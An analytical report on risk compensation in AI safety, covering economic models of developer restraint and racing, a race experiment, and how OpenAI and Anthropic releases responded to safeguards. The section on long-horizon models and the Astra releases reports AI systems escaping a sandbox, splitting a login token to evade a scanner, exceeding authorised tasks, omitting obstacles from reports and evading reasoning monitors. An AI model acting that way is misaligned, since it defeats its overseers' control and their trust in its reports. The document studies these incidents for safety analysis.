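Every improvement in safety benefits a planner who counts everyone's welfare. It also benefits a developer that bears only part of the harm, but it may leave other people worse off. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley problem". If a system is very unsafe, even a selfish developer withholds it, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too. If the system is very safe, releasing it is good for almost everyone. At intermediate levels of safety, releasing it is worthwhile for the developer but not for society.

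Suppose a release would earn the developer $10 billion, and a catastrophe would cost it everything it has, $100 billion. Society as a whole would gain $50 billion from the release but lose $5 trillion in a catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe if released | Developer's expected gain from release | Does it release? | Society's expected gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −$5 billion | No | $0 |
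| 5% | $5 billion | Yes | −$200 billion |
| 0.5% | $9.5 billion | Yes | $25 billion |

The developer gains from releasing the system once the chance of catastrophe falls to 10 percent, but society gains only once it falls to 1 percent. The valley is the range between these thresholds. Safety work that moves the system from the first row to the second does great harm, but work that moves it all the way to the third does good. Total risk is higher in the last row than in the first, even though society is better off, so the valley is a narrower problem than backfire.

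The same gap can appear in Trammell's model if the lab has less to lose than everyone else. Let *k* be 1 for the lab and 5 for the rest of society, and suppose that capability is worth the same to both and cannot exceed 3. The lab starts to deploy AI when *S* passes 1, and society is then worse off than it would be without any AI until *S* reaches about 6.4. Raising *S* from 2 to 4 would therefore still leave society worse off than having no AI, but raising it from 2 to 8 would leave society better off.

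One of Trammell's readers doubted that labs and safety researchers have such different goals, since many people in both groups hope for great benefits from AI. The reader thought they mainly disagree about how large the risk is. Trammell expected to find real differences in goals, such as in how much people care about the distant future, but agreed that beliefs about the risk might matter more. A developer that underestimates the danger can enter the valley even if it cares about everyone. Guest and colleagues similarly note that a developer might enter it unwittingly, because nobody can measure the risk precisely.

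Guest and colleagues add that a regulator, or a public that puts pressure on companies, might also relax too early. If a system is capable enough to be dangerous during training, the valley can arise before release, when the developer decides whether to train it. They don't estimate how wide the valley is or say whether any current system lies in it. The externality implies that the valley exists, but its width depends on how much of the harm a developer would bear, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill the developer.

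### Whether developers are holding back

The main objection to applying Trammell's model to AI came from a reader, who replied that backfire requires developers to be holding back a lot because of safety, and that they were not. The reader thought they might never do so, because the world might develop AI at almost full speed until it either succeeded or ended in disaster. In that case safety work would simply be good, since developers would have no caution to relax.

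Trammell mostly agreed about the present. He wrote that he did not know whether compensation was a large effect in AI, and that safety worries were not yet restraining developers much. But he thought there was a good chance this would change. If a system could bring utopia but carried a large risk of catastrophe, its developer would want much more capability than it dared to use. His model predicts the largest response to better safety in that situation.

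The same reader argued that much safety research would help even in that more cautious future. When many developers hold back, the greatest danger comes from whichever one believes the risk is lowest. Suppose every developer would release a system if it thought the risk was below 1 percent, the true risk is 3 percent, and their estimates range from 0.5 to 10 percent. The most optimistic developer would release it. Research that narrowed the estimates to between 2 and 4 percent would stop that developer. Such research measures a system's risk without reducing it, so it does not let developers gain the same capability at less risk.

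There is some evidence that computing power limits developers more than caution does. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites a filing in which Anthropic stated that demand for computing power had historically exceeded its capacity. In Gan's main scenario, a lab at full speed uses 50 percent of its computing power to improve its models, 5 percent for safety research and the rest for customers. Research speed grows with the square root of the computing power used for it. If such a lab decided that its AI was safe enough and moved all the computing power for safety research into improving its models, its research would speed up by only about 5 percent.

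That calculation covers only the speed of research, but a developer can also hold back a finished model. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI made this decision because the model fell short on safety. We can therefore no longer claim that developers never hold anything back, at least in OpenAI's case.

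OpenAI's restraint still looks small. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, points out that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before. The company held back one model while releasing others quickly. In Trammell's model, it looks closer to the lab that already uses 2.5 of a possible 3 than to the lab that uses 1. If so, better safety would have sped up the release of that one model, but most of the reduction in risk would have remained.

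OpenAI may have held the model back partly because it was a worse product, and not only out of caution. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions and took actions outside its assigned tasks. Guest and colleagues note that developers may hold back a badly aligned system because it would not be useful. To the extent that this was OpenAI's reason, fixing the fault would still lead to a release, but because the product had improved rather than because OpenAI had become more relaxed about danger.

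Competition could also erode restraint. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find conditions under which firms race even when they expect winning to leave them worse off.

Restraint may also rise and fall with visible accidents. The 2026 post *assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* compares safety effort to a thermostat. Warning signs make companies and governments more careful, which leads to fewer warning signs, and people then relax. According to the post, companies had much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety after the Hugging Face incident, in which an AI hacked a company. Outside research that prevents such incidents might therefore lead companies to do less safety work of their own.

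In this account, the offset comes mainly from less safety effort, whereas the lab Trammell describes responds by increasing capability. The post's argument is plausible but rests largely on one incident, and its author expects the adjustment to be delayed and jerky. The argument has the same problem as Wilde's thermostat for drivers, because people may respond to warning signs without returning to any fixed level of safety. If restraint does depend on visible accidents, work that fixes only visible faults is the most likely to reduce restraint.

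Governments could also impose restraint. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a single lab under a limit on the monthly risk of catastrophe. If the lab would otherwise exceed the limit, it slows down just enough to meet it and moves the freed computing power to safety research. More productive safety research then lets the lab move faster while the monthly risk stays at the limit. The limit therefore builds in risk compensation, but total risk need not rise, because the dangerous period also becomes shorter. At a constant risk of 1 percent a month, the total risk would be 26 percent over 30 months of development and 18 percent over 20 months.

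## When competing AI developers respond to better safety

An AI developer with rivals has more to gain from using better safety to move faster than one working alone. A more capable model is worth more to its existing customers and also attracts customers from other firms. The developer bears only part of the danger it adds, because a catastrophe would also hurt its rivals and everyone else. Rivalry can therefore add to the offset, but it isn't required, since even the lone lab in Trammell's analysis could respond to a safety gain by making catastrophe more likely.

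Suppose a new technique halves the danger of AI models at every level of performance. A firm that expects a rival to use this safety gain to release a stronger model could lose the market if it keeps to its own plan.

### The safety-performance tradeoff

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled this choice in a 2022 working paper, and the research group Modeling Cooperation turned their model into a web app. The model starts from a frontier, a curve showing the best performance a firm can get at each level of safety. A firm that accepts more danger gets a more capable system if nothing goes wrong, as an investor takes on risk for a higher expected return.

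A safety insight makes systems safer at every level of performance. Firms then trade some of that added safety for higher performance, and competition can lead them to give up all of it.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two firms compete for a prize, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance. The chance of a disaster, which leaves both with nothing, is their average performance multiplied by *d*, the danger of each unit. If one firm chooses performance *x* and the other *y*, the first firm's chance of getting the prize is

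*x* / (*x* + *y*) × (1 − *d*(*x* + *y*)/2)

When both firms choose *x* = 1/(2*d*), neither can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is then *d* × *x*, which is one half whatever the value of *d*.

| Danger per unit of performance | Performance each firm chooses | Chance of disaster | Chance of disaster if performance cannot exceed 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 50% | 50% |
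| 5% | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.5% | 20 | 50% | 25% |
| 1.25% | 40 | 50% | 12.5% |

Each time the danger halves, both firms double their performance, and each still wins half the time. A company that owned both firms would get the prize either way, so it would keep performance low and the risk close to zero.

The last column adds what Modeling Cooperation calls a performance boundary, beyond which more performance is too expensive to be practical. Firms at the boundary can't trade added safety for more performance, so every further safety gain lowers the risk. In the web app, too, small safety insights don't lower the risk until firms reach the boundary.

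Modeling Cooperation therefore suggests that safety improvements may be most useful when companies care little about safety, because such companies are probably already at the boundary and have no restraint to relax. But the boundary could move if a safety technique also helps researchers invent more capable systems, and even firms that had reached it could then offset some of the safety gain.

In some versions of the model, a safety insight raises total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. It happens only if the insight works at every level of performance and the model uses a particular formula to determine who wins.

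The formula matters just as much in the two-firm example. Suppose the odds of winning depend on the difference between the firms' performance instead of the ratio, and each extra unit raises a firm's odds by 22 percent. At a danger of 10 percent per unit, both firms still choose 5 and the risk is still 50 percent. But when the danger halves to 5 percent, they triple their performance to 15 and the risk rises to 75 percent. An extra unit always counts the same under the difference rule, whereas the ratio rule makes it count for less when both firms already perform well. Nobody has measured which rule is closer to the market for AI, so a backfire in this kind of model is weak evidence that one would happen in practice.

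### Three labs in a race

The economist Li Gan (2026) quantifies this response in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models three labs during the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At the baseline speed, each lab devotes 50 percent of its computing power to capability research and 5 percent to safety research, as in Gan's earlier scenario. The period then lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stood to gain.

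Using a capable model adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk because nobody yet knows its properties. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both risks. A year of research at the baseline rate cuts the risk at every later stage by about 64 percent. A lab that slows down therefore knows more when it reaches the most dangerous stages, but it also spends more months exposed to risk before then.

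In the model, each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for capability research. A month's delay reduces a lab's expected payoff by about 0.25 percent because the payoff arrives later, and by another 2.5 percent because the lab becomes less likely to win commercial leadership. A one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third when all three are level.

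A month's delay is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the lab's chance of surviving by at least 2.75 percent of its current value, from 25 to about 25.7 percent. If all three labs slowed down together, their chance of surviving would rise three times as much, to about 27 percent, and none would lose ground. But each lab controls only its own third of the danger. It accepts another month of delay only if the same delay by all three would cut the total hazard by at least

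*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* = 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a lead improves a lab's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this threshold, the externality for 0.5, and the contest for 7.5. If the labs together chose one speed to maximise their joint payoff, their threshold would be 0.25 percent, so they would go far more slowly.

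| Reasons to hurry, besides discounting | Computing power used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither | 0.06% | 6% |

Neither force alone produces nearly as much risk as the two together. The externality makes each lab treat danger as a third of its true size, which triples the relative weight of every reason to hurry, including the contest. The share of the risk attributed to the contest is therefore somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap between 75 and 6 percent, but removing it after the externality closes only 39 percent.

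The result depends heavily on how much a lead improves a lab's odds. If a lead helps half as much, the labs use 8 percent of their computing power for capability research and the risk falls to 49 percent. If it helps twice as much, they use 95 percent and the risk rises to 81 percent. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) likewise finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead gives a larger chance of victory.

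Adding labs has a similar effect. With two labs, 11 percent of their computing power would go to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 53 percent. With four, those figures would rise to 95 percent and 81 percent.

Gan also considers labs that publish every capability finding immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research changes the speed and danger of one shared frontier, so both the contest and the externality disappear. Real open-source releases are much less complete, since they often come late and labs keep some research private. Foreign rivals can also use whatever the labs publish.

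### How much of a safety gain the race cancels

Gan tests how the labs respond to a safety gain by making each month of safety research more productive and letting the labs choose their speed again.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs keep their old speed | Research share they choose | Risk at that share | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
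| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

The race cancels about a quarter to a third of the gain, so better safety research still makes catastrophe much less likely. In the bottom row, the labs are spending as much as they can on capability research, because the other 5 percent goes to safety. This limit, a performance boundary, helps explain why the offset is smaller there than in the row above.

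The offset is only partial because more productive safety research has two opposite effects on the value of waiting. The labs learn more in each month of delay, but less danger remains to be removed. At the baseline speed, these effects nearly cancel, so making safety research 10 percent more productive lowers the value of another month of delay by only 2 percent. That gives the labs slightly more reason to hurry.

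If safety research is less productive to begin with, improving it can make the labs slow down. At three quarters of the baseline productivity, waiting achieves so little that the labs use 95 percent of their computing power for capability research, and the risk is 89 percent. Restoring the baseline productivity would cut the risk to 81 percent if they kept that share the same. But they reduce the share to 50 percent, and the risk falls to 75 percent. Their response nearly doubles the reduction in risk, from 8 percentage points to 14.

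In Gan's model, labs that coordinate their speed also respond to better safety, and they respond proportionally more than competing labs do. When safety research becomes 1.25 times as productive, their research share nearly quadruples, from 0.06 to 0.22 percent, and their risk falls from 5.8 to 4.9 percent. They respond more because they were very cautious to begin with and so had much more caution to relax. Rivalry therefore greatly increases risk in the model, but it doesn't make labs respond more strongly to every safety gain.

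Requiring labs to do more safety research has a similar effect to making that research more productive. If every lab must use 25 percent of its computing power for safety, the labs use the rest for capability research and leave none for customers. The risk falls from 75 to 54 percent. Judging by the results for more productive research, it would have fallen to roughly 46 percent if the labs had kept their research share at 50 percent, so the offset is again about a quarter. The White House Accord of September 2026 provides for safety audits but lets each lab choose its speed, so in the model it would not remove the reason to race.

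### Where Gan's numbers come from

The 18 months, the 75 percent risk and an estimate of how much a strict safety regime would help come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They are the group's judgements about one scenario, not measurements of real labs. Gan also assumed that racing labs would use half of their computing power for capability research, and then set the strength of the contest to make them choose that share, so the model isn't evidence that labs race this hard.

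The range of 26 to 34 percent covers three levels of productivity in this scenario only, and the uncertainty about the true offset is much wider. Gan also studies a scenario in which the race carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, but reports no offset for it. In that scenario, the labs' threshold for accepting another month of delay is only 1.7 percent, and on average the externality accounts for more of the extra risk than the contest does.

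If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, discounting and the externality are enough to push labs past the assumed speed even without competition. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although respondents weren't asked to assume a race at full speed. If the danger is that low, labs would already be racing harder than in the baseline and would have less restraint to give up when safety improves.

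The calibration also fails if the period lasts less than about 13 months at full speed. The danger is then concentrated in so few months that slowing down adds a lot of exposure, and labs don't settle on a 50 percent share however strong the contest is.

The model also assumes that each lab's safety share is fixed, so a lab can't respond to better safety research by doing less of it. This probably makes the offset too small. Labs in the model also earn nothing from serving customers, who might reward them for being safe.

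### Spending less on safety

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom but slows the firm down. As the number of firms rises, each shifts resources from safety to speed.

In the model, firms start racing even at an expected loss once their number passes a critical level. Dziuda, one of its three creators, explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it might as well join and hope to win.

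Giving every firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, but its effect on danger depends on the number of firms. A few firms may use some of the extra resources for safety and reduce the danger. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources increase the danger.

A technique that reduces the work needed to make a model safe is partly like extra resources. Suppose a firm has 100 researchers and needs 20 of them to make its model acceptably safe. A new technique lets 10 do the same job. The firm could keep all 20 on safety and get a safer model, or move 10 of them to speed and get a model sooner that is as dangerous as it would have been without the technique. If the analogy holds, firms in a crowded race are more likely to move the researchers. The analogy is loose, though, because the technique also makes each safety researcher more productive, which is a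 reason to keep more of them on safety.

### Business customers who want safer models

Competition can also push developers towards safety when their customers bear the harm from accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Bad advice damages the agencies' reputations but doesn't directly harm the provider. However, a safer model is worth more to the agencies, so the provider can charge more for it and has a reason to invest in safety.

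The provider may still invest too little in safety, because it negotiates a fee with each business separately and gets only part of the benefit. The businesses would collectively be willing to pay for more safety, but negotiating separately doesn't lead them to do so.

Competition leads each business to spend more on safety than would be best for the industry's combined profit, because having fewer accidents lowers its costs relative to its rivals'. But competition also lowers profits, which can reduce the total amount the businesses invest.

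In the model, businesses respond in a way very similar to risk compensation. Each business has an amount of safety that is worth paying for, and it adds only what the provider has not already supplied.

| Safety supplied by the provider | Safety added by the business | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 100 |
| 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 120 | 0 | 120 |

When the provider raises its contribution from 40 to 80 units, the business cuts its own by 40, so the model becomes no safer. The offset is 100 percent, although the business saves money. Once the business has nothing left to cut, any further investment by the provider makes the model safer. Their total contribution never falls, so this response can't cause a backfire.

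Tsoy reaches a more hopeful conclusion than the racing models mainly because of which harms the model includes. It covers ordinary accidents that businesses notice and pay for, and leaves out catastrophic risk. It also assumes that more safety training never makes the AI less useful, so a provider can't improve performance by neglecting it. That may be roughly true of bad legal advice, but it is much less likely to be true of dangers that customers can't see or that would mostly hurt other people.

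Tsoy's model also largely leaves out extra use, because it assumes that accident costs are too small to have much effect on how much each business produces. If a safer chatbot led travel agencies to use it for many more customers, accidents could fall by less than the model implies.

### An experiment with an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people respond to danger when they have a rival. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the decisions of 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, each chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each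 round.

The player who had moved furthest won a £2 prize but could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that differed between groups of players. If the maximum was 90 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds would face a 45 percent chance of a setback.

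| Maximum risk of a setback | Players analysed | Average share of Unsafe choices after round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60 and 90 percent groups, and found no significant difference. This is surprising because the stakes for the players were quite different. In a simplified version of the game with four strategies, starting with Unsafe is the best response to a similar opponent when the maximum is 60 percent. When the maximum is 90 percent, the only stable strategy is to start with Safe and then copy the other player.

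The researchers added the 10 percent group later. Its players chose Unsafe more often, but the difference is hard to interpret. About 69 percent of them were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group and 43 percent in the 90 percent group. The difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for nationality, age, sex and attitudes to risk.

Even if the maximum risk caused the whole difference in behaviour, players compensated very little. If behaviour had not changed, cutting the maximum from 90 to 10 percent would have reduced the average player's risk of a setback after winning from about 51 to 5.6 percent. With the Unsafe choices players actually made, the risk fell to 6.4 percent, so their behaviour offset about 2 percent of the expected reduction. They could have taken much more risk, since they still chose Safe more than a third of the time.

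The rival's previous choice seemed to matter more. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their planned tests had failed, so it needs confirming. Some pairs may also have been more reckless than others from the start, which would make the players seem to copy each other. With the researchers' preregistered method, which allows for such differences, the effect was less than half as large as in the most similar of their other analyses and just missed statistical significance.

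The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe in a round, a player who was one step further ahead had about 26 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. The estimate was in the opposite direction for players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival. In theory, too, falling behind doesn't always lead to gambling. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, a state that is behind and not very capable doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

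If AI companies behaved like these players, they would keep most of each safety gain, because they would hardly adjust their choices to the danger. They would also take a lot of risk whether or not the technology was safe. Gan's labs respond much more strongly because they calculate the effect of every change in danger, which the players had little time or practice to do. Real companies have far more time and expertise than the players, but they can't see their risk on a screen as the players could.

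If companies copy their rivals, one company's response to better safety could also spread to the others. A company that used a safety gain to move faster might lead its rivals to hurry, even if their own systems were no safer, while one that kept the extra safety might encourage them to slow down. Gan's model contains a weak form of this effect. When one lab cuts its research share from 50 percent to almost zero, the other two cut theirs to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent.

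The experiment can't show how much rivalry adds to risk compensation, because every participant had a rival. A better test would give some players a rival and let others develop the technology alone, then make Unsafe development less dangerous halfway through. It would also need a setback that hurts both players. In this experiment, a setback could hurt only a winner, so there was no externality. In Gan's model, the externality triples the weight of every other reason to hurry.

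## Whether AI releases and users' caution have responded to safeguards

AI companies have held back a model several times, added safeguards, and then released it or put it back into use, so safety can limit how developers use their models. It is much harder to show that better safeguards led to a release that raised total risk. The evidence about users is somewhat stronger because researchers can compare the same people with and without an automated system, though much of it comes from studies of cars.

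### Training from human feedback

Trammell suggested that training models with human feedback might have caused risk compensation among AI developers. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer, which makes it more reliable if nothing else changes. Trammell thought the added reliability might be making some labs comfortable releasing more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, models than they otherwise would. He offered no data for the idea.

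The history of GPT-4 fits the idea that safeguards lead to wider release. OpenAI finished training the underlying model in August 2022 but released GPT-4 only in March 2023, after about six months of safety work. It then reported that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden content. OpenAI would probably not have released the model as widely without this work, given that it waited half a year for it.

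Other releases suggest that developers did not need human feedback to release a model. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 from 2020, before it had trained the model this way, and in 2023 Meta published one version of Llama 2 with such training and one without. Human feedback also makes a better product. When OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, raters preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original, which was more than 100 times as large. A company would want to release such an improvement even if it cared nothing about danger. The conjecture is therefore plausible for GPT-4, but nobody has separated the effect of the labs' comfort about safety from the effect of their wish to sell something people liked.

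### Safeguards as a condition of release

Some companies have since made safeguards a formal condition of release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company must sufficiently minimise the risks of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field before deploying it. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also requires safeguards during development. An internal group recommends which safeguards are enough, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice.

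Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Paths and Waystations in AI Safety* describes the logic of such policies. It defines a developer's "safety range" as the capabilities the developer can safely develop with its current methods. Better methods widen the range, and restraint keeps the developer inside it. A company that follows this logic will respond to better safeguards by building stronger models, which the policy is meant to allow.

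Suppose a company will release any model with less than a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. It has released one model with a risk of 0.8 percent and is holding back a stronger one with a risk of 1.6 percent. A new safeguard then halves both risks.

| What the company offers | Total risk | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, before the safeguard | 0.8% | |
| Weaker model, with the safeguard | 0.4% | 0% |
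| Stronger model instead, with the safeguard | 0.8% | 100% |
| Both models, with the safeguard | about 1.2% | about 200% |

The company keeps to its policy in every row because the limit applies to each model, not to the total. Real policies are less exact. OpenAI, for example, has to judge when it has sufficiently minimised a risk, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether better safeguards or a looser judgement led to a release.

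### Models that waited for safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections than it had used before. Its policy required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was that capable, but could no longer rule it out.

The protections included classifiers, separate programs that watch for dangerous requests and answers and block them. In Anthropic's tests, an earlier version of the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden answers from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, almost a twentyfold reduction. Anthropic's policy required either these protections or evidence that Opus 4 was not dangerous enough to need them. The classifiers therefore probably allowed an earlier release, but it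 is unclear how much earlier.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar sequence inside a company. Employees had limited access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. Its instructions were to post some results only to Slack, the company's chat service. Instead, it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results publicly on GitHub. During another task, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so the model split the token in two and reassembled it later.

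OpenAI paused access and turned these failures into new tests. It trained the model to retain instructions for longer, and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions, because each step can look harmless alone. When the company replayed a small set of past cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and what they missed was minor. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

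GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of safeguards allowing a public release. OpenAI's August 2026 statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, gives two reasons for greater caution: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

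Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause covered certain training runs and lasted two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), but some larger runs were delayed longer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing needed for new monitoring at about 20 percent. If all of a company's work needed that much more computing and the company could not get more chips, it would have to do about 17 percent less work. A safeguard that takes a lot of time or computing can therefore reduce exposure as well as hazard.

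On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release. In OpenAI's tests, where people or programs tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell nearly fivefold, from 41 to 8.5 percent.

Astra is also much better at cyberattacks than Sol. If each request that got through did five times as much damage, the whole safety gain would disappear even if use did not increase. OpenAI reduced this danger by initially limiting the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It also expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, and planned to reduce unnecessary interruptions over time. Loosening the safeguards in this way could also shrink the safety gain, though better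 classifiers might let the company interrupt people less without letting more attacks through.

Whether these safeguards raised or lowered risk depends mainly on whether OpenAI would have released Astra without them. The delay suggests that OpenAI would not have released it in September, but OpenAI might not have held it back for as long as a year. Customers without access to Astra might also have used a rival's model, which carries its own risks.

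### From GPT-6.1 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

Later the same month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and the other of whether it accurately reported what it had done. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had also become more persistent, and that OpenAI said it needed to balance that ability against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence makes an agent more useful on long tasks, but it had also led the earlier long-running model to break out of its sandbox.

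OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main findings of the company's safety tests. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It was also the first model at the High level for AI self-improvement that OpenAI had released outside the company. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

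These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show what changed after GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have repaired the shelved model or started from a different one. It may also have relied more on outside safeguards such as monitoring, or accepted a fault it had found unacceptable in September. The weakness in reporting looks similar to one of GPT-6.1's faults, but the tests may have measured different things, and the problem may have been much smaller.

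Risk compensation would look like a company releasing a more capable model with similar alignment scores and stronger safeguards. But we would see the same thing if capability grew regardless of safeguards and the company added whatever protection each model needed. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading and the challenges harder as models improve. If that is right, better safeguards have to make models much safer just to keep the danger from growing.

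OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the GPT-6.2 test results, said the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases. That suggests more restraint than Trammell saw in 2024, and so more restraint that a better safeguard could relax. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for shelving the model but objects that a private company should not make such decisions alone. The same discretion would also let a company release its next model.

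### Assurance and adoption

Governments often count extra use among the benefits of safer AI. The British government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) recommended supporting AI assurance, which includes independent testing and certification, to "increase trust and adoption". In April 2025 the White House budget office titled its instructions to federal agencies *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

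In 2025 the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG published a survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries. Roughly four in five said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had protections such as human oversight, reliability monitoring or independent checks, which is the response governments hope for. But people may not act as they say they would in a survey, and in the same study two thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking it.

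Programmers' behaviour also raises doubts about how much distrust limits use. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, 84 percent of respondents used AI tools or planned to, up from 76 percent a year earlier, even though the share who distrusted the tools' accuracy rose from 31 to 46 percent. Use might have grown faster if trust had held up. But better tools and pressure from employers evidently mattered more than distrust, so greater trust might increase use less than governments expect.

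Certification may also describe how safe a system already was without making it safer. Any extra use it brings then adds to total harm, unless the certificate leads buyers to replace a more dangerous product.

### What drivers do when the car helps

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from the model's launch, describes it as the company's most aligned model and says "you can delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment." If users follow this advice, they will delegate more because the model is safer, which will increase their exposure to risk. Driver assistance offers the best evidence of how people respond to a machine that does part of a job they must still supervise.

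Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen speed and slows it when traffic ahead slows. Lane centring also steers the car within its lane. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that American insurers fund, studied 40 drivers around Boston for four weeks. On motorways, they exceeded the speed limit 95 percent of the time with either system on and 77 percent when driving manually. On roads with a limit of 55 miles an hour, those who sped went a little over 1 mile an hour faster with assistance. The institute estimated that the faster driving would raise the risk of a fatal crash by about 10 percent, leaving aside any benefit from the technology.

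The study compared the same drivers with the systems on and off, so the result can't be due to reckless drivers buying cars with more assistance. But the drivers chose when to switch the systems on, and may have done so on stretches where they would have sped anyway. Cruise control also holds a car at the chosen speed, whereas a driver using the pedal sometimes slips below the limit. Some of the extra speeding may come from this difference rather than from drivers feeling safer.

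In the institute's month-long study of 20 drivers, those who used lane centring were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end as at the beginning. By then they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. A month without a serious failure gives a driver good reason to think that failures are rare, but little information about how bad the next one will be. The sample is very small, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

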